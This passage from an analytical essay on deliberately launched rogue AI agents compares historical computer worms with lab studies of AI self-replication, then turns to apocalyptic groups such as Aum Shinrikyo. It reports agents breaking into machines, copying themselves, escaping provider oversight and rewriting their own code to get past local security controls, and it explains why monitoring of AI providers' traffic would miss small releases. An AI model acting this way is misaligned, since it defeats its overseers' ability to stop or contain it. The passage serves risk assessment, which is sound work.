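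Mowshowitz welcomed experiments like ChaosGPT as early warnings. Mowshowitz argued that people were going to turn language models into agents whatever anyone advised, so it was better for them to start with weak models and for the danger to grow gradually. The alternative was what Mowshowitz called an agent overhang, in which models become very capable before somebody suddenly turns them into agents.

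ChaosGPT is quite strong evidence that somebody will try to launch a rogue AI. It took six days for someone to do so, and the user got past the only warning by typing one letter. A single case can't show how common such people are, but one is enough for Bengio's argument. The case is hardly evidence about whether an attempt would succeed. A few tweets don't show that catastrophe is possible, and the failure isn't very reassuring because it came mostly from weaknesses that later agents have partly overcome.

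## Computer worms released on purpose

Computer worms are programs that copy themselves from one computer to another without a person acting each time. They are the best-known examples of software that people have released without keeping any way to stop it, whereas the person who started ChaosGPT could stop it by pressing two keys. A worm is much simpler than an AI agent, since it follows fixed instructions and makes no plans. But worms are the closest thing to a track record for deliberate launches, because the author starts the worm knowingly, it always has another machine to try, and the author can't recall it from other people's computers.

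According to Spafford (2003), in *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, researchers at Xerox PARC built the first worms in the late 1970s to do useful work on a network of cooperating machines, and took the name from a science fiction novel. The worm that made the idea notorious came about ten years later.

### The Morris worm

In October 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, began writing a worm that would spread across the internet. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit ruling that upheld his conviction, he wanted to demonstrate how poor the security of computer networks was. He meant the worm to reach many machines while using too little computing time for anyone to notice. He also made it hard to detect and read so that other programmers could not easily kill it.

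Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue who helped to fight the worm, is less sure about the aim. Morris has never explained himself in public, and the code doesn't reveal a motive. It contained no commands to cause damage, which Morris could easily have added, but nothing to stop the spread either. *Cornell Panel Concludes Morris Responsible For Computer Worm* (Meredith, 1989) summarised Cornell's own inquiry for the university's newspaper. The panel thought Morris might have had no explicit purpose, and accused him of "reckless disregard" for the probable consequences. He was a reckless launcher on any of these accounts.

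Most of the trouble came from how often the worm copied itself onto computers it had already infected. Several copies would slow a computer down and reveal the worm, so it checked each machine for an existing copy and normally didn't add another if it found one. Morris worried that programmers would defend their machines by making them report a copy that wasn't there, so he had the worm copy itself anyway one time in seven.

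That might have worked if the worm had rarely reached the same machine twice. Morris also expected people to restart their computers every week or two, which would clear out any accumulated copies. But the worm returned to the same machines far more often than he had guessed. Spafford records that one computer in the University of Chicago's physics department logged more than 225 infection attempts between midnight and 7:30 in the morning. If every attempt had reached the check, the rule would have allowed about 32 extra copies. Spafford also found that the check often failed on machines the worm had already overloaded.

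Morris released the worm on the evening of 2 November from a computer at MIT, to hide that it came from Cornell. It reached Stanford by about nine o'clock and Berkeley by about eleven. At the University of Utah, the load on one machine reached 100 within an hour of infection, compared with a normal level below 10. Princeton's main computer crashed soon after midnight.

Nobody knows how many machines the worm infected. The usual figure of 6,000 comes from a television interview at MIT on the Thursday night, described in *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989), an account of MIT's response. Two MIT officials told the crew that the internet had 60,000 computers and that the worm had infected perhaps 10 percent of the 2,000 at MIT. The percentage was "a pure guess", but reporters applied it to the whole internet. The General Accounting Office, which audits the US government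 for Congress, pointed out that other sites had different proportions of vulnerable machines. Its report (GAO, 1989) cited a Harvard researcher who had asked users over the network and estimated the total at 1,000 to 3,000. The same researcher estimated the losses at between $100,000 and $10 million.

### The warning that arrived too late

Morris soon saw that the worm was spreading much faster than he had planned and phoned Andy Sudduth, a friend at Harvard. At 3:34 on Thursday morning, Sudduth sent an anonymous message to a mailing list for network specialists. It contained three steps for stopping the worm and, according to the FBI, a brief apology.

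Hardly anyone read the message in time because the worm had clogged the network carrying it. Eichin and Rochlis traced the copy that reached MIT and found that it had waited 20 hours at one relay and then taken another six hours to arrive. The message named a flaw that the people fighting the worm were still working out at six o'clock on Thursday evening, so Morris's change of heart might have saved them most of a day if the network had been working.

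The clean-up had started without him, and programmers at Berkeley posted a partial fix before six on Thursday morning. Many sites disconnected themselves, which protected their machines but also kept them from receiving instructions. MIT's Media Lab stopped accepting mail and posted a notice saying it would not resume until someone found a cure and a way of "telling everyone how to do it without using email". At Purdue, machines with the first fix were reinfected because it closed only one of the worm's ways in.

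By Thursday night Purdue had found a simple way to make a machine immune, and Berkeley had posted repairs for the remaining flaws. Groups at MIT and Berkeley had turned the worm back into readable code by Friday morning. Most sites were free of it by Friday evening, and traffic was close to normal by the following Tuesday. A few sites stayed disconnected for more than three weeks. Stray copies kept trying to infect machines until early December, although their author had wanted them gone a month earlier.

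The worm did no permanent damage, partly because of who happened to write it. Computer experts told GAO that with a few changes, it could have erased files or altered them without anyone noticing for weeks.

### How a worm grows and why it stops

A small example shows why worms surprise people. Suppose that 10,000 computers share a flaw and that one of them has a worm. Every hour, each copy tries one of the 10,000 at random. If I machines out of N have the worm, the number of new infections in the next hour is roughly

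I × (1 − I/N)

The part in brackets is the share of machines the worm has not yet reached. At first it is almost 1, so nearly every attempt succeeds and the number of copies doubles each hour. Later, more and more attempts land on machines that already have a copy.

| Hour | Infected machines | New infections per copy in the next hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 32 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 973 | 0.90 |
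| 12 | 3,361 | 0.66 |
| 13 | 5,592 | 0.44 |
| 14 | 8,057 | 0.19 |
| 15 | 9,623 | 0.04 |
| 16 | 9,986 | less than 0.01 |

The worm takes ten hours to reach the first tenth of the machines and five more to reach nearly all the rest. Growth is exponential at first and levels off as targets run out, a pattern called logistic growth.

If owners have patched half of the 10,000 machines before the worm appears, it can infect at most 5,000. It also spreads more slowly, because half of its attempts fail from the start. The number of copies grows by half each hour, so the worm takes about 18 hours to reach 1,000 machines instead of about ten.

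Cleaning up infected machines works best late in the outbreak, when the worm is running out of targets. If owners cleaned and repaired a quarter of the infected machines every hour, the worm would spread much faster than they could remove it at hour 5, when each copy produces one new copy an hour. By hour 14, each copy produces only 0.19 new copies an hour, so they would remove copies faster than the worm could make them. Qu and colleagues describe the same race between copying and takedown for self-funding agents.

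Real outbreaks are messier than the simple model, because worms clog the networks they travel on and people unplug their machines. They can also be much faster. *Information Security* (Dacey, 2003), GAO's testimony to Congress on software flaws, describes the Slammer worm of January 2003, which hit at least 75,000 systems and reached more than 90 percent of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes. To spread that fast from a single machine in the simple model, the number of infections would have to double at least every 35 seconds. That leaves people no time to coordinate a response or write a patch. Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier, but many owners had not installed it.

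### Four later worms

The Blaster worm appeared on 11 August 2003 and infected more than 120,000 unpatched computers in its first 36 hours. A week later, somebody released Welchia, a worm intended to help. It entered computers through the same flaw, removed Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's patch, but it produced so much traffic that it blocked the networks it was supposed to protect.

The US Navy's intranet had escaped Blaster because its antivirus software recognised that worm. Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reported that Welchia then almost halted web services on 50,000 of the Navy's PCs, and that the Navy did not contain it until Wednesday. The Navy already had the patch but was still testing it, because earlier patches had caused problems. Nextgov's *Attack of the worms* (2003) quotes a Navy captain who called Welchia "an unintentional denial-of-service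 attack", and reports that the worm also hit the Department of Veterans Affairs. In a message to the Bugtraq mailing list, Nicholas Weaver (2003) thought the Navy's experience should be the "final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms.

Welchia's author presumably meant well and had a sensible goal, but neither limited the worm's traffic. The author also overrode network owners who had reasons for waiting to patch. Someone who launches an AI agent to repair other people's systems could easily make both mistakes.

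The people who launched Stuxnet had far more skill and money. Security researchers discovered the worm in June 2010. David Sanger of The New York Times reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had built it to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Neither government has officially admitted this. The worm probably destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Its makers had strong reasons to keep it inside the plant, but the security company Symantec counted about 100,000 infected computers by late September 2010, roughly 40 percent of them outside Iran.

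Stuxnet's developers were better at limiting its damage than its spread. The worm carried out its sabotage only where it found the particular industrial equipment it was built to target, and it was set to stop spreading in June 2012. Someone launching a worm can build in limits like these when the target is one known plant, but it is much harder to see what the equivalent would be for an AI agent with an open-ended goal such as making money.

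The outbreak of the WannaCry worm ended early by accident. On 12 May 2017 the worm began locking files on computers around the world and demanding payment. Within days it hit hundreds of thousands of systems and disrupted Britain's National Health Service, according to *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026). On the first day Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed an unregistered web address in the code and registered it to track the outbreak. Each new copy of the worm tried to contact that address and shut itself down if it got an answer, so Hutchins had unknowingly triggered a kill switch. The US and British governments later blamed North Korea for the attack.

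This stopped most of the spread but did not help people whose files were already locked. It is not much to rely on in future, because somebody had to find the switch, and the author of the next worm can leave it out.

NotPetya, which appeared on 27 June 2017, shows how much damage a worm can do even if it soon stops spreading. It struck first in Ukraine and within hours reached companies including the Danish shipping firm Maersk and the American drug maker Merck. The US and British governments blamed the Russian military, yet the worm also hit the Russian oil company Rosneft. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying did not bring the files back. Guan and colleagues, citing the journalist Andy Greenberg, put the worldwide damage at more than 10 billion dollars. Most of that damage happened before anyone could organise a response.

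Both 2017 worms exploited a flaw that Microsoft had patched months earlier. The patch did not always protect against NotPetya, which could also spread to patched machines once it was inside an organisation's network.

### From worms to AI agents

Morris was a capable programmer who wrote every line of his worm and considered reinfection in advance, but he still misjudged what it would do overnight. Someone who launches an AI agent understands it far less, because they probably didn't train the model and can't predict its actions by reading its weights. Testing would help, but Morris's mistake only showed up across thousands of machines, and a launcher can't easily test at that scale.

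An agent could also keep running after its launcher wants it stopped, as Morris's worm did. Morris was about as well placed to stop his program as a launcher could be, because he wanted to stop it within hours and knew exactly how it worked. An agent's launcher may be unable to tell others how to stop it, since the agent could have changed its tools or moved its files since its release.

The main difference between a worm and an AI agent is that a worm's methods are fixed when its author releases it. Guan and colleagues argue that patching a finite set of flaws has therefore been enough to interrupt the spread of every worm so far. An AI agent could examine each machine and try another method if the first failed, so patching one flaw would leave other routes open. Guan and colleagues built an AI worm that works this way and ran it in an isolated network.

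An agent that can write a new attack for each type of machine has more potential targets, which makes N larger in the model. The Morris worm ran on only two families of computer, and Spafford thinks it reached at most 10 percent of the internet because the other machines were too different. The agent's pool of targets can also grow during the outbreak, as it finds flaws nobody had known about or reads about ones that owners have not yet fixed. Infections would still level off as they do in the table, but later and at a higher number.

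People have contained many worms, however, and others have faded by themselves. Even hundreds of thousands of infections have never caused a permanent loss of control over the internet. This is partly because the worms were simple. They ran out of machines with the right flaw, and once a few experts had taken one copy apart, they understood all the others. An agent that adapts would weaken both advantages, because experts might learn its goal and tools from a captured copy without learning what another copy would try next.

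Other reasons should carry over to AI agents. Owners can still disconnect an infected computer, wipe it and reinstall clean software. An agent also has to carry a language model with it or stay connected to one. The first piece of the Morris worm to arrive on a new machine was 99 lines of code, whereas a capable model takes up many gigabytes and needs a powerful chip to run at a useful speed. An agent should therefore spread more slowly than Slammer and be easier to notice. It would also be limited to machines that can run the model, unless copies on other machines can send their requests to those.

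The record is also less reassuring than it looks, because the people behind these worms had little reason to build something that would resist removal for years. Morris seems to have been curious, Welchia's author wanted to help, and the governments behind the other worms presumably wanted to keep using the internet. How well defenders have done against people who were careless or had limited aims can't show how they would do against someone who wanted the worst possible outcome and had the skill to pursue it.

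It still seems most likely that defenders would contain an agent not much more capable than today's within days or weeks. But the agent could still cause financial damage comparable to NotPetya's, and containment becomes less likely as agents get better at finding new ways into systems. Defenders would also rely on their networks to coordinate the response, as they did in 1988, when the instructions for stopping the worm were delayed at a relay for 20 hours.

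## Self-copying AI in laboratory tests

Past worms followed fixed instructions, so they are only a rough guide to how an AI agent would spread. Several research groups have tested self-replication by AI agents directly, on machines that the researchers controlled. In self-replication, an agent copies itself, or the model it runs on, to another machine and starts the copy there. A launcher who wants an agent to outlast them needs this ability more than almost any other, because an agent that can't copy itself stops when somebody switches off one computer.

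### The picture in 2025

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, broke self-copying into four parts. *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025) gave models 201 tasks that tested whether an agent could obtain resources such as money and computing, get a model's weights off the servers that held them, set up copies on new machines, and keep its access to those machines.

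No model could do all of this. The AI Security Institute found that models were consistently good at obtaining computing power, for instance at finding their way around the websites of companies that rent it out. They struggled to install themselves on the machines and to hold on to them. One of the harder tasks required an agent to place copies of itself across a network, and then tested whether a copy could do the same job. The institute also cautioned that a model able to pass every task separately might still fail at the whole sequence. (Its own accounts differ on whether it tested five models or seven.)

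Someone who deliberately launches an open-weight model can skip part of this list. They already have the weights, so the agent doesn't have to steal them, and they can pay for the first machine. The agent still has to set up copies and keep access, the tasks on which the models did worst.

### Copying on request

In the same year, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) at Fudan University in Shanghai reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, they reported that 11 of the 32 AI systems they tested could already copy themselves. Some of the successful models had as few as 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested their own models and judged the risk of self-replication minimal. Pan and colleagues said they had followed the same procedure.

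The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the Fudan group set an easier test. Its earlier paper on two models, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), counts a replication as successful if a running AI creates a separate copy that works equally well and keeps running. This can take more than 30 steps of planning and action, but it doesn't require the agent to break into a machine, pay for one, or keep the owner from deleting the copy, so a system could pass and still fail much of RepliBench.

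The researchers also supplied the goal. They connected each model to a harness, told it to replicate, waited until it reported that it had finished, and checked the result. The figure of 11 out of 32 is therefore the number of systems that could copy themselves when told to, and doesn't show how many would do so unasked.

The tests' reliance on a direct instruction is a serious gap for anyone worried about accidents, but it hardly matters for a deliberate launch, because the launcher can type the instruction, as the user behind ChaosGPT did. The Fudan researchers also tried leaving out the direct instruction and planting a file which stated that the system would be permanently shut down because it might replicate. Even then, people had set up a situation in which copying was an obvious response.

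Pan and colleagues found that models with greater general intelligence were better at replicating themselves. If that pattern has held, more than 11 of 32 comparable systems would pass today.

### Copying after a break-in

In May 2026, Palisade Research published experiments by Air and colleagues that included a break-in, a step the Fudan definition leaves out. Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model, succeeded in 6 to 19 percent of attempts, depending on the security flaw. The newer Qwen3.6-27B reached 33 percent despite being less than a quarter of the size. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 percent of attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33 percent.

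In the 81 percent result, Opus 4.6 was installing copies of a Qwen model rather than of itself, because Anthropic keeps the Opus weights on its own servers. The experiment shows that a strong model can spread a weaker one, but each copy is only as capable as Qwen. Only the Qwen agents replicated themselves, and their successful copies could attack another machine and install a further copy there.

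### An AI worm on a company network

Guan and colleagues published the most realistic of these tests in June 2026. They built an isolated network of 33 virtual machines to resemble a company's servers, office computers and smart devices. They released an AI worm on it in 15 separate seven-day runs, with no human help after the start. The worm had no advance information about the machines or their flaws. It used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single data-centre chip, and the researchers did not retrain the model.

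On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained administrator control of 23.1 machines and installed working copies on 20.4 of them, or 62 percent of the network. Copies made further copies for an average of 5.1 generations, and in two runs for seven. (The paper also states that the worm exploited 73.8 percent of the network. That figure appears to be a share of the vulnerabilities it identified, because 23.1 out of 33 machines is 70 percent.)

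The worm gained full control in 44 percent of individual attempts. Two thirds of the failures came from mistakes in the attack code, after the model had chosen a suitable approach. The worm succeeded overall because when one copy failed to get into a machine, another could try later, possibly with a different approach.

Once the worm controlled a machine, it installed a copy of itself 88 percent of the time. Much of this success came from tools that Guan and colleagues wrote after the model kept making errors when it tried to install itself unaided. The tools handled most of the installation and left the model to deal with whatever went wrong. Guan and colleagues argue that the harness around a model now limits such agents more than the model does. They have withheld the important details of their harness and are working with their university on a way for vetted researchers to request access.

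A launcher can therefore download a suitable model but not this worm. Building an equivalent would take considerable security expertise, although coding agents may be able to supply a growing share of it. For now, the need for that expertise counts against Bengio's expectation that a launcher's technical ability will matter less and less.

The worm could also use flaws that became public after its model's training ended. The researchers added three machines with flaws disclosed in April and May 2026 and gave the worm access to public information about those flaws. It took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Computer owners had months to install the patch for the flaw that WannaCry used, but they would have far less time against a worm that can exploit a flaw within days of its disclosure.

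The AI worm was slow by the standards of older worms. Slammer reached most of its targets in ten minutes, whereas the AI worm needed about five days to reach half of a small network, because each target took hundreds of calls to the AI model. The number of copies also grew roughly in a straight line at first, without the early doubling seen in the simple model of worm spread, possibly because all the copies shared a pool of chips in the laboratory, so a new copy added no computing power.

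### Why nobody could cancel its account

The worm built by Guan and colleagues is designed to run its model on the machines it has captured, so unlike ChaosGPT, it doesn't depend on an account with an AI company. Infected machines without a suitable chip send their requests to infected machines that have one, and if one of those goes down, the requests go to another. No AI company receives the requests, so none can refuse them or limit their number. The attacker also pays nothing for each further infection, since the victims supply the computing power and electricity.

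This design still depends on powerful chips, and the test network had only five machines that were supposed to have them. If defenders found and unplugged every captured machine with such chips, the remaining copies would have no model to run. The main experiments couldn't fully test Guan and colleagues' claim that the worm has no single point of failure, because the laboratory's shared pool did the computing. In a separate test with real chips attached, the worm set up its own model and launched a working copy in 22 of 32 attempts.

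The network was also much easier to attack than most real ones. The researchers had given every machine at least one flaw, every machine could reach every other, and none ran antivirus software or any other active defence. The flaws were realistic, though, because they came from lists of weaknesses that attackers commonly use. The 62 percent result therefore measures how well the worm exploits weak machines once it finds them, but not how many it would find in an ordinary company. If only one machine in ten had such a flaw and the worm did equally well against those, it would capture about two of the 33 and waste a lot of time on the 30 or so without one.

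Guan and colleagues deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding, so it left traces that ordinary monitoring could detect. The test may therefore understate the threat, since a malicious attacker would presumably try to remove those traces. But nobody was looking for the worm during the experiment, so the lack of concealment did not hinder it. It is still unknown how the worm would perform against a company with working defences, with or without concealment.

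Several times, after failing to break into a machine or copy itself, the agent changed its own code, sometimes in ways that got around local security controls. The researchers concluded that they couldn't rely on any safeguard the agent could alter, so they enforced containment from outside the virtual machines. Someone who launched an AI worm like this couldn't count on a built-in limit staying in the code, as Stuxnet's makers could when they gave their worm an end date.

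### Spreading through cheap devices

An AI worm that needed a data-centre chip could not run in most homes. According to *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), which Anthropic published in October 2026, small models may be only months away from copying themselves across devices such as smart ovens and off-brand television boxes.

The researchers first bought 15 Android television boxes for about $55 each and ran a version of Google's Gemma 4 model on them. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, explains that the model's 26 billion parameters were too many for the memory of any one box, so each box ran a piece of it. The setup worked, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*, reports that it produced less than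 half a token (a word or part of a word) per second. At that rate, a reply of 1,000 tokens takes more than half an hour.

Zhou and Freeman also tested whether a small model could prepare an unfamiliar device by itself. A model with nine billion parameters got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware. When copies left notes for later copies, the setup success rate rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as much as 84 percent. Access to advice from the much stronger Opus 4.8 made no measurable difference, according to Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026). The improvement from notes is probably the more important result, because it suggests that an AI worm could improve as it spreads without anyone retraining the model.

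The last experiment combined the steps. The researchers set up eight cloud computers to behave like Android devices, placed a worm on one and left the others open to anyone who connected. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when doing them in sequence, much as the AI Security Institute had cautioned in 2025.

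However, GLM-5.2 is too large to run on a television box. Red Code reports that the agents installed Llama3.1-8B, a far smaller model. The copies were therefore much weaker than the model that made them, as with Opus 4.6 and Qwen. A worm that relied on GLM-5.2 would still need some larger computers. For a worm to run entirely on cheap devices, a small model would have to manage the whole process by itself.

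Zhou and Freeman forecast that small models will match GLM-5.2 at this task by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. The October reports describe no small model that had done so, though in early December the deadline was still a few weeks away. Any match would be in a simplified test, and Zhou and Freeman say only that small self-copying models may be possible soon afterwards.

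Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, disputed the warning, saying that the researchers' own software had started the agents, that the agents had explicit instructions to spread, and that the target machines didn't require a password. Nolan quotes him as saying that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still did not support the headline's claim.

As with the Fudan study, the first two objections matter for accidents but not for a deliberate launch. The missing passwords weaken the study more, because a real worm would often have to get past a login. But some real devices are this badly protected. Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices that criminals could control remotely, had infected more than two million, most of them off-brand television boxes.

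### How fast it would grow, and what it would gain

Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to double every few days. Red Code estimates that preparing a device takes 28 to 51 hours with the small Qwen model and 71 to 150 hours with Gemma. Growing from one device to two million takes about 21 doublings. If every copy made one new copy in the estimated time and nothing went wrong, the Qwen worm would reach two million devices in roughly 25 to 45 days and the Gemma worm in 62 to 131.

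Those are best cases for the worm. Failed attempts and a shortage of unprotected devices would slow it down. Stanciuc reports that internet providers could also notice large file transfers between devices that don't normally communicate, and could quarantine the affected customers. Defenders would have weeks to do this, compared with minutes for Slammer.

Spreading this way would gain an agent little computing power. A network the size of Kimwolf would have about as much as 40 of Nvidia's H100 chips, whereas companies train their best models on many thousands. If computing power matters as much as Bengio and colleagues think, an agent spread over two million television boxes would be less dangerous than the size of its network suggests. It would still be hard to get rid of, because no one could switch it off from one central place. That might appeal to a launcher who mainly wants an agent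 to survive, but it would be of little use to one who wants the agent to work out how to cause a catastrophe.

### What nobody has shown yet

The experiments tested different parts of the process.

| Study | Did the agent have to break in? | Did it copy the model it ran on? |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | No | Yes, in 11 of 32 systems |
| Palisade Research | Yes, through planted flaws | Yes for Qwen, no for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 |
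| Guan and colleagues | Yes, through planted flaws | Yes, in a separate test |
| Zhou and Freeman | No, access was open | No, the agents installed a smaller model |

The largest gap in the published results is that no defenders remove copies while an agent spreads. Qu and colleagues describe a race between copying and takedown, and these experiments measure only the copying. Guan and colleagues expect surviving copies to retake machines that owners have cleaned. This is plausible if the owners don't also repair the flaw, but it is inferred from the design rather than observed in a test.

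It is also unclear how long a copy would last. The runs by Guan and colleagues ended after a week, and the researchers had left out features that would help the worm stay on a machine. Outside the lab, owners restart computers, reinstall software and throw old devices away. Keeping access was one of the models' weak areas in RepliBench, and the later studies concentrated on spreading. Models have improved a good deal since 2025, so the RepliBench result may no longer hold, but a week-long test on an undefended network can't show how long a copy would last in real conditions.

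Finally, the agents in these tests had little to do except spread. A launcher who wanted an agent to make money or kill people would need it to do that too, and a worm that makes hundreds of calls to its model for each new target may have little computing power left. More copies could help once the agent had captured enough good chips, but it is hard to see how copies on television boxes would.

The results suggest that a skilled team could already release an AI agent that spreads through badly maintained networks for days, perhaps longer. Someone with no security background probably couldn't, unless another person published a working harness. That barrier may not last, because most of the failures in the company network came from faulty code, and newer models are much better at writing correct code.

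### Outside the laboratory

No self-sustaining AI release in the wild had been confirmed as of June 2026. That month, *Signals in the Noise* acknowledged that nobody could check its detection methods against real incidents of AI operating outside human control, because none had been confirmed. Red Code's account of the Anthropic study, from October, also notes that the research does not demonstrate an autonomous AI worm in the wild.

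This is more reassuring about large releases than small ones. According to *Signals in the Noise*, the most reliable way to detect a runaway agent is to watch the traffic going to the few companies that run advanced models for others. An agent running on its own or stolen hardware sends them no traffic, so a small release could go unnoticed, particularly if it failed within a few days. A large release would be much harder to miss because it would have to move big model files between thousands of machines.

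The outside experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried less about AI getting out of control than about criminals using agents to automate familiar kinds of hacking. That seems right for the near future, since many more people want to make money from crime than want an AI that no one can control. But a worm that costs its owner nothing per victim would appeal to criminals, and one who released it expecting to stay in charge could find that the agent had altered the code meant to control it.

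## Aum Shinrikyo and others who have wanted mass death

Bengio's argument requires only one of what he called "genocidal humans", but that person must want mass death, have the means to start a dangerous agent, and be willing to give up control of it. The best evidence about such people comes from attacks with older weapons. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese religious group that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, is probably the clearest case of a private group with both apocalyptic aims and a lot of money.

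Much of what outsiders know about Aum Shinrikyo's weapons programmes comes from a team led by former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig, which interviewed former leaders of the group, some of them on death row. The team published its findings as *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011).

### From yoga to the apocalypse

Shoko Asahara, a partly blind acupuncturist, started Aum as a yoga studio in the mid-1980s. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Asahara at first predicted an apocalypse that his followers could help avert. He later taught that nobody could avert it and that only members would survive, and finally decided that the group should bring it about. The last change seems to have followed the 1990 parliamentary election, in which Aum spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes.

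By then the leaders had killed people. After a follower accidentally drowned in 1988, they secretly burned the body to keep the police away. The next year they killed a friend of his who wanted to leave, and then a lawyer who represented members' families, along with the lawyer's wife and baby son. About a dozen people in the inner circle carried out most of the serious crimes, and each crime made it harder for them to quit.

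According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), a US staff inquiry, Aum had assets of about $1 billion. Members handed over their savings and homes, and the group ran computer shops and noodle restaurants and sold Asahara's bath water at $20 a bottle. It recruited physicists, doctors and chemists from good universities. The chief chemist, Masami Tsuchiya, reportedly joined because Aum had better laboratories than his university. (The group's spokesman had a master's degree in artificial intelligence.)

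### The biological weapons that hurt nobody

Aum began with botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known. Danzig's team estimated that Aum produced about 450 tonnes of liquid, which members sprayed from trucks in 1990 near two US naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament, the Imperial Palace and the headquarters of a rival religion. Nobody fell ill from the spraying. The liquid also did not sicken the mice Aum tested it on, or a member who fell into a tank of it and nearly drowned.

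In 1993 Aum sprayed anthrax bacteria from the roof of one of its buildings in Tokyo. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), an account of the launch of Danzig's study, quotes one member recalling that the pump "spouted like a whale". Neighbours complained about the smell, and the police took samples but did not test them until after the subway attack. The bacteria were a harmless strain used in animal vaccines. Two leading members said Aum knew this and planned to make the strain deadly by genetic engineering, but Bleek thinks the group almost certainly could not have done so.

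Danzig attributes the failure mainly to a lack of hands-on skill. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological work, had studied viruses and was not adept at growing bacteria. Bleek adds that Aum faced several other obstacles and would probably have failed even with the right bacteria. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, took the failure as a sign that a mass-casualty biological attack requires much more than money and motivation.

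The group was also badly run. Its leaders exaggerated the progress of their projects to please Asahara, and they shelved the weapons work several times because they feared the police. They looked into plasma guns, giant mirrors in space and an earthquake machine they hoped to find described in Nikola Tesla's papers. Asahara eventually concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

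### The sarin attacks

Aum did better with chemistry, where a trained person can follow a recipe. Japanese prosecutors said Asahara planned to make 70 tons of the nerve agent sarin and spray it from a helicopter. Aum's factory made about 30 kilograms before an accident stopped production.

On 27 June 1994 Aum members released sarin from a truck in Matsumoto, beside a building where three judges lived. The judges were about to rule on a land dispute involving the group. The attack killed 8 and injured 140, according to the Public Security Intelligence Agency's *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*. The judges fell ill and the ruling was late, as Aum had wanted.

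On 20 March 1995, five Aum members punctured bags of sarin on Tokyo subway trains during the morning rush hour. The agency counts 13 deaths and more than 5,800 injuries. A fourteenth victim died in 2020 after years of severe after-effects, according to iNFOnews' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing* (2025). Chemical weapons experts told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that tens of thousands could have died if the sarin and the method of spreading it had been better. Aum had hurriedly made the sarin the day before. It no longer had the Matsumoto truck, apparently because it had destroyed the evidence after a leak at its compound.

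Aum killed 27 people in all, according to ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing*. The toll was terrible, but it was tiny compared with the group's aim of hastening Armageddon.

### Would Aum have given up control?

Both sarin attacks had fairly ordinary purposes. The first was meant to delay a court ruling, and the second, according to the Senate inquiry, was meant to disrupt a police raid that the leaders knew was coming. The attackers took an antidote afterwards. Aum also had ministries modelled on those of the Japanese government, with Asahara at the top, which looks like preparation for ruling whatever was left. This suggests that Asahara would have preferred an AI that obeyed him.

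Asahara might still have launched an AI that wouldn't spare his followers. In 1992 he took about 40 of them to Zaire on a supposed medical mission, and US Senate investigators found it believable that they were looking for the Ebola virus. An epidemic, like a rogue AI, can't be called back once it is released. If the group did want Ebola, it was willing to consider a weapon that could spread to its own members. Someone who believes that prophecy protects the faithful has less reason to worry about control, so a group can want to survive and still launch something that would kill it.

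### The Palm Springs bombing

On 17 May 2025 a car bomb damaged a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. It injured four people and killed only the bomber, 25-year-old Guy Edward Bartkus. The Week's *Bombing of fertility clinic blamed on 'antinatalist'* reports that the FBI called the attack terrorism and said Bartkus had "nihilistic ideations". His writings seemed to express anti-natalist views, according to PBS's *Authorities say suspect in California fertility clinic car bombing left behind 'anti-pro-life'* (2025). Anti-natalists think it is wrong to bring new people into the world, which doesn't by itself imply that anyone should be killed.

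Prosecutors later charged a second man, Daniel Park, with supplying explosive chemicals. The two had met in anti-natalist forums and shared a "belief that people shouldn't exist" (complaint, quoted in OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs*, 2025).

The federal complaint cites records from an AI chat application showing that Bartkus used it to research explosives. Officials have not described him giving an AI agent a goal or leaving one to run. An agent in early 2025 could not have done much for him, so we can infer little from his choice of a bomb about what such a person would do now.

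Bartkus's beliefs, if the officials describe them correctly, fit a deliberate launch much better than Asahara's do. He had no chosen people to save and no demands to bargain over, and he died in his own attack. But he also had far fewer resources. This may be a general pattern, because a large organisation has to offer its members a future, and most people who want no future for anyone will find it hard to recruit. If so, people who wouldn't mind losing control of a dangerous weapon will usually lack the money and helpers to build one. A capable AI agent would weaken that pattern, since a loner could use it in place of an organisation.

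### Bostrom's apocalyptic residual

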